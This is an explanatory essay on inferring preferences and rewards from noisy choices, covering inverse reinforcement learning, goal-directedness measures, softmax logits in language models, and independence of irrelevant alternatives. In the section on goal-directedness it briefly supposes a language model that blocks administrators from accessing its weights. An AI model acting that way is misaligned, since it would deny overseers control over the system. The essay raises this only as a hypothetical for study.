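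Ziebart and colleagues fitted both models to journeys by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They then used the models to predict 7,403 held-back journeys. The most probable route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The improvement over the action model was statistically significant but small, and a set of weights can predict routes well without reflecting the drivers' actual preferences.

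When actions have random outcomes, the route formula is only an approximation. Ziebart later developed a version called maximum causal entropy, which makes each action depend only on the information available at that moment.

### Comparisons and other evidence

With only two options on the menu, the softmax formula reduces to

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1} + e^{\beta r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_1 - r_2)}}$$

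where *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the rewards of the two options. Statisticians know this as the Bradley-Terry model. Developers of chatbots use it to train reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores to make the people's picks as probable as possible, usually with β fixed at 1. If raters prefer one answer to another seven times in ten, the best-fitting gap between the scores is again 0.85. The gap may reflect disagreement between raters rather than noise in each rater's picks. In any case the softmax here is an assumption about the raters. It doesn't tell us whether the language model that developers then train on these scores has preferences.

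*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends the idea to behaviour that doesn't look like choosing from a menu. The observer first decides what the person could have done instead, which gives the menu. The observer then links each option to something a robot might do, because the reward function applies only to the robot's behaviour. The person is then modelled as a Boltzmann-rational chooser, whose probability of picking an option depends on the expected reward of the linked robot behaviour.

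| What the person does | Assumed menu | Robot behaviour linked to the option |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two demonstrations | The two behaviours shown | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing it | The behaviour itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stop where it is, or carry on |
| Gives an instruction in words | Every available instruction | Any behaviour that fits the words, all equally likely |
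| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | Any history that ends in that state, all equally likely |

If someone switches a robot off as it heads for a vase, the robot can infer that stopping had a higher reward than carrying on. Shoes lined up by a door are also evidence about rewards, because someone made the effort to arrange them.

Jeon and colleagues warn that when a person hasn't been given an explicit set of options, the observer may assume the wrong set. For example, if a person leaves a robot running because they don't know where the off switch is, an observer who assumes they chose between switching it off and letting it continue will wrongly count their inaction as approval.

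### Any behaviour fits any reward

All these methods assume a rule that leads from rewards to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can learn when we don't know the rule. They call this rule a planner, which can be any function that maps a reward function to a policy. The observer sees only the policy and must infer both the planner and the reward function. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer knows the policy perfectly in every state, so further observation can't help.

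For any policy and any reward function whatever, some planner connects them, if only the planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Take someone who always drinks tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. A sensible account is that she likes both and finds that each suits its time of day. But her behaviour fits the following pairs equally well:

- She has no preferences at all, and her planner is a fixed rule: tea in the morning, coffee in the afternoon.
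- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does at each time of day and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner takes the lowest immediate reward.

Her choices also fit the reverse of the sensible account, in which she has the opposite tastes and systematically pursues what she likes least. In the softmax formula, this reversal changes the signs of both β and the utilities. A chooser with β = 1 who values tea 0.85 above coffee takes tea with probability 0.7, as does a chooser with β = −1 who values coffee 0.85 above tea. Only the product of β and the utility enters the formula, so the two choosers also have the same choice probabilities on every larger menu.

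Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that an observer who uses an inferred reward to act on an agent's behalf risks a large loss. Whatever the observer does, some reward compatible with the agent's behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't dismiss the anti-rational tea drinker as contrived by preferring the simplest explanation, even though scientists often choose this way between theories that fit the data equally well. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and their argument has three steps.

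A very short program can compute the policy from any planner and reward that fit the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A very short program can also build each of the three pairs in the list from the policy. These pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy, and must be among the simplest that fit. The mirror image is about as simple as the original pair, because changing two signs takes almost no extra code.

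Finally, the sensible pair is probably more complex than the three in the list, because it also has to specify how far each action falls short of what the person wants. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people would need to include the size of this bias for each product. It would also need to settle what counts as a mistake, a question on which cultures differ and individuals change their minds.

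Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex, and support this with examples. Even if the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity gives no reason to choose an account over its mirror image, which is equally simple but assigns the opposite tastes.

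Researchers can exclude the mirror image by assuming that people tend to get what they want. Requiring β to be positive is one version of this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and compare their result to Hume's argument that facts alone never imply what ought to be. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and so must share assumptions of this kind. If researchers could state a small set of them, they might be able to infer the rest from data. Some have modelled particular biases, such as planning too few steps ahead, and inferred them together with the preferences. Others start from a Boltzmann-rational planner and adjust it to fit the data.

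We can reasonably assume that people mostly pursue what they want, because we know roughly from our own experience how wanting leads to action. The same assumption is much larger when made about a program trained to predict text.

### When the choice rule is slightly wrong

If we accept that the agent pursues its rewards but get the details slightly wrong, we may not be able to detect the error from the data. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is exactly a softmax of some set of action values, and that some reward function produces those values. In a single environment, the Boltzmann-rational model therefore fits every such policy perfectly, even when the agent isn't Boltzmann-rational.

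They worked out which errors are harmless with unlimited data. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational and the observer has only the value of β wrong, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. This is why tea remained the favourite once the observer allowed any difference in value. With any other error in the choice rule, the ranking may be wrong. The observer will still identify the best policies as long as the agent takes the best action more often than any other in each state. A chooser with Thurstone's Gaussian noise meets this condition, but one who usually takes the first option listed may not.

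The discount factor and the effects of actions must also be exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error on a scale from 0, when the inferred and true rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However close the assumed discount factor is to the true one, the error is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5. This contradicts what Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022, that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

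Suppose an agent receives 90 points for entering a room and loses 100 when it leaves one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts for 90 on entry, so the visit is worth zero. If the agent's discount factor is instead 0.91, the loss counts for 91, and the agent will tend to avoid the room. An observer who assumes 0.9 will conclude that the agent dislikes the room, even though the true rewards give no reason to avoid it at that discount factor.

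Small errors in the observed probabilities can also reverse the inferred ranking. An agent that chooses tea over coffee with probability 0.501 and one that does so with probability 0.499 behave almost identically, but they rank the two drinks in opposite orders.

These theorems show that bad cases exist, but not that they are common. Skalse and Abate suggest ruling some of them out by restricting the candidate rewards, but then we need to know that the true reward is still among the candidates. They also recommend combining choices with other kinds of data and checking the learned rewards carefully. When a language model makes a single choice from a menu and the choice has no later consequences, discounting doesn't matter, but the assumed choice rule could still be wrong.

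### Measuring whether there is a goal at all

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent has a goal and infers which one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mathematics to measure how goal-directed a system's behaviour looks. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The measure compares two predictions of the system's behaviour, one assuming that the system pursues some utility function *U* with a certain degree of reliability, and the other assuming that it acts at random.

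For a single decision with *n* possible actions, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and π is the system's actual policy. The "soft-optimal" policy π<sub>β</sub> chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility. MEG's expectation averages over the situations the system meets and the actions it takes. MEG uses the β that best predicts those actions, so a system can score above zero without being competent. For several decisions, MEG adds up the improvements in prediction and uses action values that allow for noise in later steps.

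MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Suppose getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The value of β that best predicts the mouse's moves is then ln 2, or 0.69, because the odds of going towards the cheese are *e*<sup>2β</sup> = 4. The average log-probability of the moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 with this β, and ln 0.5 = −0.69 if both directions are predicted to be equally likely. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision with two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

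Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. Reversing their signs doesn't change it either, because β can be negative. A mouse that runs away from the cheese with probability 0.8 therefore also scores 0.19. The score indicates that the mouse is unlikely to be reaching or avoiding the cheese by accident, but not whether it wants the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. That would distinguish the two mice, but only by assuming that agents don't pursue what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this assumption can't be inferred from behaviour.

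If we don't know the system's goal, we can compute the score for every utility function in some set and take the highest. The result depends heavily on which functions are in the set. For example, a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, reaches the cheese half the time, so it scores zero for utility functions that depend only on the cheese. If the set also includes utility functions that depend on the direction of movement, the mouse gets the maximum score, because a desire to go left predicts its behaviour perfectly.

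MacDermott and colleagues found the same dependence in a small simulated world. They took policies that were optimal for reaching a goal area and enlarged the area from one square up to four along each of two edges. The score for the true goal fell, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The score over a broad set of utilities stayed higher because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone. The best-scoring utility was therefore narrower than the goal for which the policy was optimal.

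This is a serious limitation for language models. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for utilities defined on its own actions, if the set of utilities is rich enough. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. A model that always answers "tea" would get the maximum score for wanting to write "tea". To learn more, we would have to measure goal-directedness towards something the text brings about, such as which drink arrives. We would also have to vary the circumstances, as the cheese's position varies for the mouse, so that getting tea sometimes requires a different answer.

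Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They consider a language model on a server that may have the goal of blocking administrators' access to its weights. Some of their objections rest on odd cases, such as a mouse that a black hole swallows whichever way it goes. They argue that random and optimal behaviour are then indistinguishable. But if every move has the same utility, every soft-optimal policy is uniform and the score is zero, which seems right.

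Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about other agents is harder to answer. The causal model behind the measure describes one agent in an environment that doesn't reason about that agent. If two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, and interpreting the move requires a theory of what each mouse expects of the other. The methods they review for interpreting such behavior become intractable as the number of possible strategies grows. A language model that interacts with users and other programs presents a similar problem.

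Their best objection is that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and in a corridor with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves. A language model that refuses to let an administrator in might be protecting its weights, or it might be following an instruction to keep strangers out. Both goals predict the refusal, so distinguishing them requires a test with an administrator whom the instruction allows in.

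## Does a softmax output layer make a language model a utility maximizer?

To infer rewards from noisy choices, we have to assume that the choices depended on rewards. A language model's softmax output layer doesn't justify this assumption. The softmax formula does describe a chooser who maximizes utility plus Gumbel noise, but we can write any list of positive probabilities as a softmax, whatever process produced them.

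The Luce rule always fits choices from a single menu, because the choice probabilities can serve as the strengths. The matching utilities are *u*(*a*) = *T* ln *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is the choice probability and the temperature *T* can be any positive number.

Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2. At temperature 1, rain has a utility of ln 0.8, or −0.22, and dry weather has ln 0.2, or −1.61. The difference is ln 4, about 1.39. If we add independent Gumbel noise to both utilities, rain has the larger total 80% of the time, as forecast. Rain has the higher utility only because the forecaster thinks it is more likely, and the forecaster may still prefer a dry day.

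Many image classifiers also end in a softmax layer, so they can be described as utility maximizers in the same way. For one photograph, a classifier might compute probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.09 for "dog" and 0.01 for "fox". The logit for "cat" is then 2.30 above the logit for "dog". This gap reflects how much more the photograph resembles the cats in the training data than the dogs, not a preference for cats. For a photograph of a dog, the gap would probably have the opposite sign. One could reply that the classifier's utility function depends on the photograph, but then no labels could count as evidence against the claim that it maximizes utility.

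Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a language model a utility maximizer in any meaningful sense. The software then always takes the token with the highest logit, but any rule that gives a single answer maximizes some reward, even if that reward is only for following the rule.

### Counting the restrictions

The Luce rule can fail to fit choice data only if the data contain more independent numbers than the rule has adjustable parameters. A menu of tea, coffee and water has three choice probabilities, but they sum to 1, so only two are free. The rule gives each drink a strength, but only the ratios of the three strengths matter, so it has two parameters and can always fit the two free probabilities.

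The same three drinks form four menus with at least two options, namely the three pairs and the full menu. Each pair adds one free number and the full menu adds two, which makes five. The Luce rule still has only two parameters, so the data must satisfy three restrictions:

- In the pairs, the log-odds of tea over coffee and of coffee over water add up to the log-odds of tea over water. With strengths of 7, 3 and 1, this is 0.85 + 1.10 = 1.95.
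- The log-odds of tea over coffee are the same on the full menu as in the pair.
- The log-odds of coffee over water are the same on the full menu as in the pair.

The number of restrictions rises quickly with the number of options, provided that we use more than one menu:

| Options | Parameters of the Luce rule | Restrictions from one menu | Restrictions from all pairs | Restrictions from all menus |
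|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 36 | 4,088 |

The Luce rule places no restriction on the choice probabilities from a single menu, however long the menu is. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one prompt gives 99,999 free probabilities, and the Luce rule has 99,999 free parameters to fit them.

These counts assume that each option keeps its strength from one menu to the next. If we let the strengths change with the menu, the four drinks menus have five parameters in total, enough to fit any five numbers. The rule is therefore testable only because we assume stable strengths.

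### Masking an option or rewriting the menu

How we remove an option also affects whether these restrictions test anything. Suppose a prompt lists three drinks and the model gives tea a probability of 0.5, coffee 0.3 and water 0.2. Masking removes the token "water" from the softmax, usually by setting its logit to minus infinity, and leaves the prompt unchanged. The other two probabilities are then divided by their sum, 0.8, which gives tea 0.625 and coffee 0.375 and keeps their ratio at 5 to 3.

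IIA therefore holds by arithmetic. If we produced all three pairs by masking options, the two free numbers on the full menu would determine their probabilities, and all three restrictions would hold exactly. The restrictions would also hold for the photograph program, so a researcher who only masked options would appear to confirm the Luce rule for any softmax.

When we rewrite the menu to list only tea and coffee, the model computes new logits from a different prompt. The probabilities might again be 0.625 and 0.375, but the softmax formula doesn't require it. If tea's probability were 0.7, its log-odds over coffee would have risen from 0.51 to 0.85 nats, and IIA would fail. Buchanan and Foster note that constant odds within one prompt follow directly from the formula, so only a comparison across prompts tests IIA. Testing transitivity also takes a comparison across prompts, because within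 one prompt each token gets a single number, and single numbers can't rank three options in a circle.

An analyst can also mask tokens without noticing. In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, one model put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two answer labels. Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" to sum to 1 masks those other tokens, and so assumes that the missing quarter would have split between "A" and "B" in the same ratio. Suppose "A" has probability 0.45, "B" has 0.30, and an asterisk that opens bold type has the remaining 0.25. Rescaling gives "A" a probability of 0.60. But if the model follows the asterisk with "A" only one time in five, its overall probability of answering "A" is 0.50.

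Some sampling settings mask tokens automatically. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, "tea" and "coffee" together pass it, so the model could never answer "water". Buchanan and Foster turned this setting off.

### Tokens are not outcomes

The axioms apply to options such as a cup of tea, whereas softmax assigns probabilities to tokens, and one option can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed total probability, so the most probable wording may not express the most probable answer.

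Suppose we ask a model which device to buy, and it gives "tablet" a probability of 0.35, "computer" 0.28 and "PC" 0.22, with 0.15 left for everything else. "Tablet" is the most probable token, but a computer under either name has a probability of 0.50. Combining the two names changes the log-odds from 0.22 in favour of the tablet to 0.36 in favour of the computer. We therefore have to add the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing before we can apply any axiom about choice.

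Pooling also makes it harder to read logits as utilities. The score of a pooled option is

$$T \ln \sum_r e^{z_r/T}$$

where the sum runs over the logits *z* of all its wordings. Buchanan and Foster use this formula to combine versions of a label with and without a leading space. The score depends on the temperature in a way that a single logit doesn't. At temperature 1, the computer is ahead by 0.50 to 0.35. At temperature 0.25, the tablet is ahead by about 1.8 to 1, because low temperatures favour the single most probable token. So although temperature can't change the order of tokens, it can change the order of the options they stand for. If we took the more probable device to be the preferred one, then changing a sampling setting would reverse the preference.

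Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require a list of synonyms. They divide each answer's probability by its prior probability, which is how probable the answer is in that type of task without the particular question. If "tablet" had a prior of 0.07 and "computer" 0.04, their scores would be 5 and 7, so "computer" would win. This makes sense for questions with a right answer, where a common wording shouldn't have an advantage. It is riskier for preferences, because a model that leaned towards tablets in every conversation would also have a high prior for "tablet", and the correction would remove some of the leaning we wanted to measure.

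*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition directly by adding up the probability that synonyms take from the listed answers. If "PC" is the only synonym in our example, the measure is 0.22. The competition can't change which listed answer comes first if the unlisted wordings together have less probability than the gap between the top two answers. With 0.6 on "A", 0.3 on "B" and 0.1 elsewhere, "A" stays ahead even if the last 0.1 belongs entirely to "B". The ranking is enough for scoring a quiz, but IIA concerns the odds of "A" to "B", which could be anywhere between 1.5 to 1 and 2.3 to 1.

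Experimenters can avoid most synonyms by asking the model to answer with a letter. However, a model may favour the letter "A" whatever it stands for, so Buchanan and Foster ask each question twice, with the labels swapped. Suppose the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1.5 when "A" means tea, and by 0.5 when "A" means coffee. If the letter adds the same amount in both prompts, half the difference between these gaps, 0.5, is the advantage of tea over coffee, and their average, 1.0, is the advantage of the letter.

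Single-token logits are even less informative when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose the reasoning favours tea in 70% of samples and coffee in the rest, and the model then names the favoured drink with probability 0.99. The log-odds at the final token are 4.6 in favour of whichever drink the reasoning favoured in that sample. Overall, the model chooses tea with a probability of about 0.70, but we could learn this only by sampling many complete answers. Buchanan and Foster restrict their experiments to one-token answers, which they compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people.

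### What Proposition 2.1 proves

Buchanan and Foster claim in their abstract that a language model's generation rule is "isomorphic to the random utility model of discrete choice", and that logits can therefore identify preferences. Their Proposition 2.1 supports the first part of this claim. It states that, for any prompt *x*, softmax sampling gives the same probabilities as adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to the logit *u<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) of each token *i* and choosing the token with the highest total. This is McFadden's result with logits in place of utilities, and it is correct.

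But the proposition allows the utilities for one prompt to be unrelated to those for another, because each *u* depends on *x*. It applies equally to the photograph program, with the picture as *x*. It also doesn't describe how the software works. To sample from tea, coffee and water with probabilities of 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09, a program could draw one random number between 0 and 1 and return tea if the number is below 0.64, coffee if it is between 0.64 and 0.91, and water if it is higher. This produces the same probabilities without adding separate noise to each drink's utility.

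To get from logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster add the assumption that

$$u_i(x) = \kappa V_i(x) + \zeta(x)$$

Here *V* is the underlying utility, κ is a positive number that is the same for every prompt, and ζ is the same for all tokens in a prompt. This equation alone rules nothing out, because if *V* can vary freely with the prompt, we can set κ to 1 and ζ to 0 and call the logits the utilities.

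Buchanan and Foster make the claim testable by tying *V* to the contents of the options. In their portfolio task, *V* is the expected return minus a penalty for risk, and the size of the penalty must be the same in every prompt. After the correction for labels, two parameters account for 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps across 680 different menus in the seven models whose logits were available. This is evidence of a stable pattern, which the proposition alone could not provide, but a model that is good at predicting what a cautious investor would write might show the same pattern.

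Buchanan and Foster are more careful in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They write that the axioms are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture" and have to be tested. Their models fail some of the tests, IIA in particular. So the case for preferences depends on their experiments, and the word "isomorphic" doesn't strengthen it.

### Preferences as patterns or as causes

Even if a language model kept the same strengths on every menu, whether it had preferences would depend on what preferences are, and economists and philosophers disagree about that.

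The behavioural view, known as revealed preference theory, treats a preference as a pattern in what someone chooses and a utility function as a compact description of that pattern. If the Luce rule held for ten drinks, nine numbers would summarize all 4,097 free probabilities across all possible menus. For a single menu, the description is as long as the data. A strict behaviourist could still say that a chooser who usually takes tea prefers tea, but this only restates the choice. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) finds it surprising that the theory has survived heavy criticism for so long, and notes that it still has considerable influence among economists.

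One critic, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that preferences couldn't explain choices if they were nothing more than choices. Whatever a person chose, the explanation would be that they preferred it. Vredenburgh (2020) argues in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that an explanation can work by unifying, without naming a cause. A preference would then explain a choice by showing that it belongs to the same pattern as many others. This defence also needs more than one menu, because a utility function fitted to a single choice has nothing to unify.

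For Hausman, a preference is a mental state that ranks the alternatives as the person understands them. The ranking accounts for everything that influences the choice apart from beliefs and constraints, and it causes the choice only in combination with beliefs. He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite opposite preferences, so we can't infer either man's preference from his choice without knowing what he believes.

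*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts part of this objection. Economists must refer to beliefs to specify which options a person is choosing between, so Pizza Vesuvio isn't on Tony's menu. Thoma argues that once the menu is right, a preference can still be just what the person does or would choose from it. Hausman answers that we then can't tell from Tony's and Vincent's behaviour what each of them chose. He adds that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was available is already a preference in his sense.

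When a language model answers "A" and "A" is the label for tea, it may be choosing tea, favouring the letter, or continuing the text in the most likely way. We have to decide which before we can say what options it was choosing between. A weather forecast doesn't reveal a preference about rain, because the forecaster doesn't choose whether it rains.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that the evidence for a theory differs from its subject matter. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. Similarly, an economist could use only choices as evidence and still conclude that people have preferences that cause those choices.

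Dietrich and List discuss the economist Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who likes large apples. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the three apples produces both choices, but the guest may be following a stable rule, such as never taking the largest. A wish for the host's approval would explain the same two choices. To decide between such explanations, they would use verbal reports, psychological data and choices in new situations. So even when choices fit no ranking of the options, the chooser may have stable preferences about something else.

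Dietrich and List also argue that we should provisionally accept preferences as real if our best theory of an agent's decisions includes them, as physicists accept electrons. They consider something a good candidate for a preference if it has the role of motivating action, setting aside how it feels to have one. They think our best theories of people clearly include preferences. Whether the same is true of language models is disputed, because a theory that the model predicts text may explain the same choices without preferences.

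A behaviourist would therefore accept choices as enough if they stay consistent when researchers change the menu, wording and labels. A program that looked up fixed strengths in a table would qualify too. Someone who thinks preferences cause choices would treat the same consistency as evidence, but would also want to see the supposed preference combine with information. A model that prefers tea should choose coffee when told that the tea has run out, and answer "B" when "B" is the answer that brings tea. Hausman intends his account only for people, but he finds Guala's case for attributing preferences to committees, animals and robots compelling, as long as "preference" then means a disposition that depends on beliefs.

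At temperature 1, the difference between two tokens' logits equals their log-odds, so the logits contain no information about a choice that the probabilities don't. Reading the logits measures very precisely what the model tends to choose. To find what causes that tendency, researchers would have to study the earlier computation that produces the logits.

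## What does independence of irrelevant alternatives test, and do language models satisfy it?

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) tests whether each option's strength stays the same when the other options change. Researchers have to test this by changing the options listed in the prompt, not by masking options in the model's output. They also have to decide what a failure would mean, since some sensible choosers also violate IIA.

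### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to IIA in 1960, against Luce's book. According to *Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015), his example used a Debussy suite and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony. Later writers tended to use buses and taxis instead.

Suppose a commuter takes a taxi half the time and a red bus the other half, so the two options have equal strength under the Luce rule. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route, timetable and fare. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the blue bus has the same strength as the red one, and the Luce rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third. Much more plausibly, the commuter would still take a taxi half the time and split the other half evenly between the buses. But then the odds of the taxi against the red bus would rise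 from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA.

Ahn and colleagues connect this to a jump in the Luce rule's predictions. Suppose the company repaints the blue bus in small steps until it is red. The taxi's probability stays at one third while the colours differ, even slightly, then jumps to one half when the buses become identical and we count them as one option.

The problem doesn't arise in Yellott's example of ten identical servings each of coffee, tea and milk, because every drink has the same number of copies. With ten servings of coffee and one each of tea and milk, all equally good, the Luce rule would give coffee a probability of 10/12.

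### Elimination by aspects

In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a theory that handles duplicates better. It treats each option as a set of features, or aspects, each with a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left. Aspects that all the remaining options share don't affect the choice, because they can't eliminate anything.

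Suppose the taxi's door-to-door service has a weight of 1. Both buses have low fares, which have a weight of 0.8, and each bus has a small advantage of its own with a weight of 0.2. If only the taxi and the red bus are available, each has a total weight of 1, so the commuter takes each half the time.

When the blue bus is added, the weights add up to 2.2. The taxi's probability is 1/2.2, or 0.45. The commuter chooses the red bus every time they pick the advantage unique to it, and half the time they pick cheapness, so its probability is (0.2 + 0.4)/2.2, or 0.27. The blue bus has the same probability. It therefore takes most of its share from the red bus and only a little from the taxi. Psychologists call this a similarity effect.

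The more the buses overlap, the further the theory departs from the Luce rule. If the buses had nothing in common, all three options would have a probability of one third, as the Luce rule predicts. The taxi would keep its probability of one half if neither bus had any advantage that the other lacked.

### The clone test

An exact copy therefore separates the two theories as far as possible. Let *a* and *b* be the Luce strengths of options A and B, and add a copy of B. The copy also has strength *b*, so the log-odds of A against B are still ln(*a*/*b*). Against B and its copy together, they are

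$$\ln\frac{a}{2b} = \ln\frac{a}{b} - \ln 2$$

Under elimination by aspects, A keeps its original probability *p*, and B and the copy get (1 − *p*)/2 each. The log-odds of A against B alone are then

$$\ln\frac{p}{(1-p)/2} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln 2$$

and the log-odds against the two copies together don't change. For example, if A has a probability of 0.6 before the copy arrives:

| | Before | Luce rule | Elimination by aspects |
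|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Probability of B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the copy | – | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds of A against B | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds of A against B and the copy together | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.41 |

An option that merely resembles B should fall in between. In the example where the buses have small advantages of their own, the taxi's log-odds rise by 0.51 against the red bus and fall by 0.18 against the two buses combined.

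### Duplicates in reward inference

Methods that infer rewards from behaviour have the same problem. A Boltzmann-rational chooser follows the Luce rule and therefore satisfies IIA, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes. The problem is worse when the options are routes (as in the work of Ziebart and colleagues) or movements, because each option has very many near-copies.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this on 77 people who chose a path around an obstacle on a small grid. One group chose between equally short paths on the left and right, and 47.5% went left. The other group had the same path on the left but three similar paths on the right. If the first group's choices reveal what the paths are worth, a Boltzmann-rational chooser in the second group should go left with probability 0.23, but 41% of that group went left.

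Bobu and colleagues propose a model that divides the exponential of each path's reward by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here *R* is the reward of path ξ, and *s* is its similarity to each path on the menu, including itself. Three near-identical paths then count as roughly one, so the predicted probability of going left stays at 0.475. The observed 41% differs significantly from 0.23 but not from 0.475. With only 37 people in the second group, though, it is consistent with any probability from about 0.25 to 0.56.

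A robot that assumed Boltzmann-rationality would misread these people. When there were three paths on the right, 41% of them went left, so the robot would have to conclude that the left path was worth 0.73 more than each of the others. The first group's choices imply that it was worth slightly less.

The same fault can affect chatbots. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine a program that guesses people's favourite pet and offers "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the people love dogs, and the other half love cats and are equally likely to pick "cat" or "feline". Adding "feline" to the options leaves the probability of "dog" at one half but lowers that of "cat" from one half to one quarter. The population therefore violates IIA even though each person's tastes are stable.

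Reward models usually assume the logit model, so they can't represent such a population. Suppose 70% of raters want informative answers and 30% want concise ones. When raters compare one answer of each kind, the reward model correctly scores the informative answer 0.85 higher. If each rater instead picks the best of four answers, three informative and one concise, the 70% split their votes, so each informative answer wins 23% of the time and the concise one wins 30%. The reward model then scores the concise answer 0.25 higher than each informative one. Under these assumptions, the ranking is wrong unless at least three quarters of raters want informative answers.

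Xu and colleagues report the same reversal with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4's answers were generally more informative and GPT-3.5's more concise. When each query contained three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's answers higher even when a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is mild in the usual method, which fits a reward model to pairs of answers, but they show that some newer training methods go wrong even with pairs.

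A different condition, also called IIA, applies to group decisions and concerns which option wins, not the ratios of probabilities. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), training on human feedback gave nearly all the probability to the majority's favourite of two options. When the researchers added preferences about a third option, nearly all the probability moved to the other original option.

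### Why samples are a poor way to test it

Testing IIA on people is difficult because ratios of probabilities are hard to estimate. Ahn and colleagues note that Luce himself thought a reliable test would take several thousand observations. If we observe *n* choices from one menu, the variance of the estimated log-odds between *a* and *b* is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{p(a)} + \frac{1}{p(b)}\right)$$

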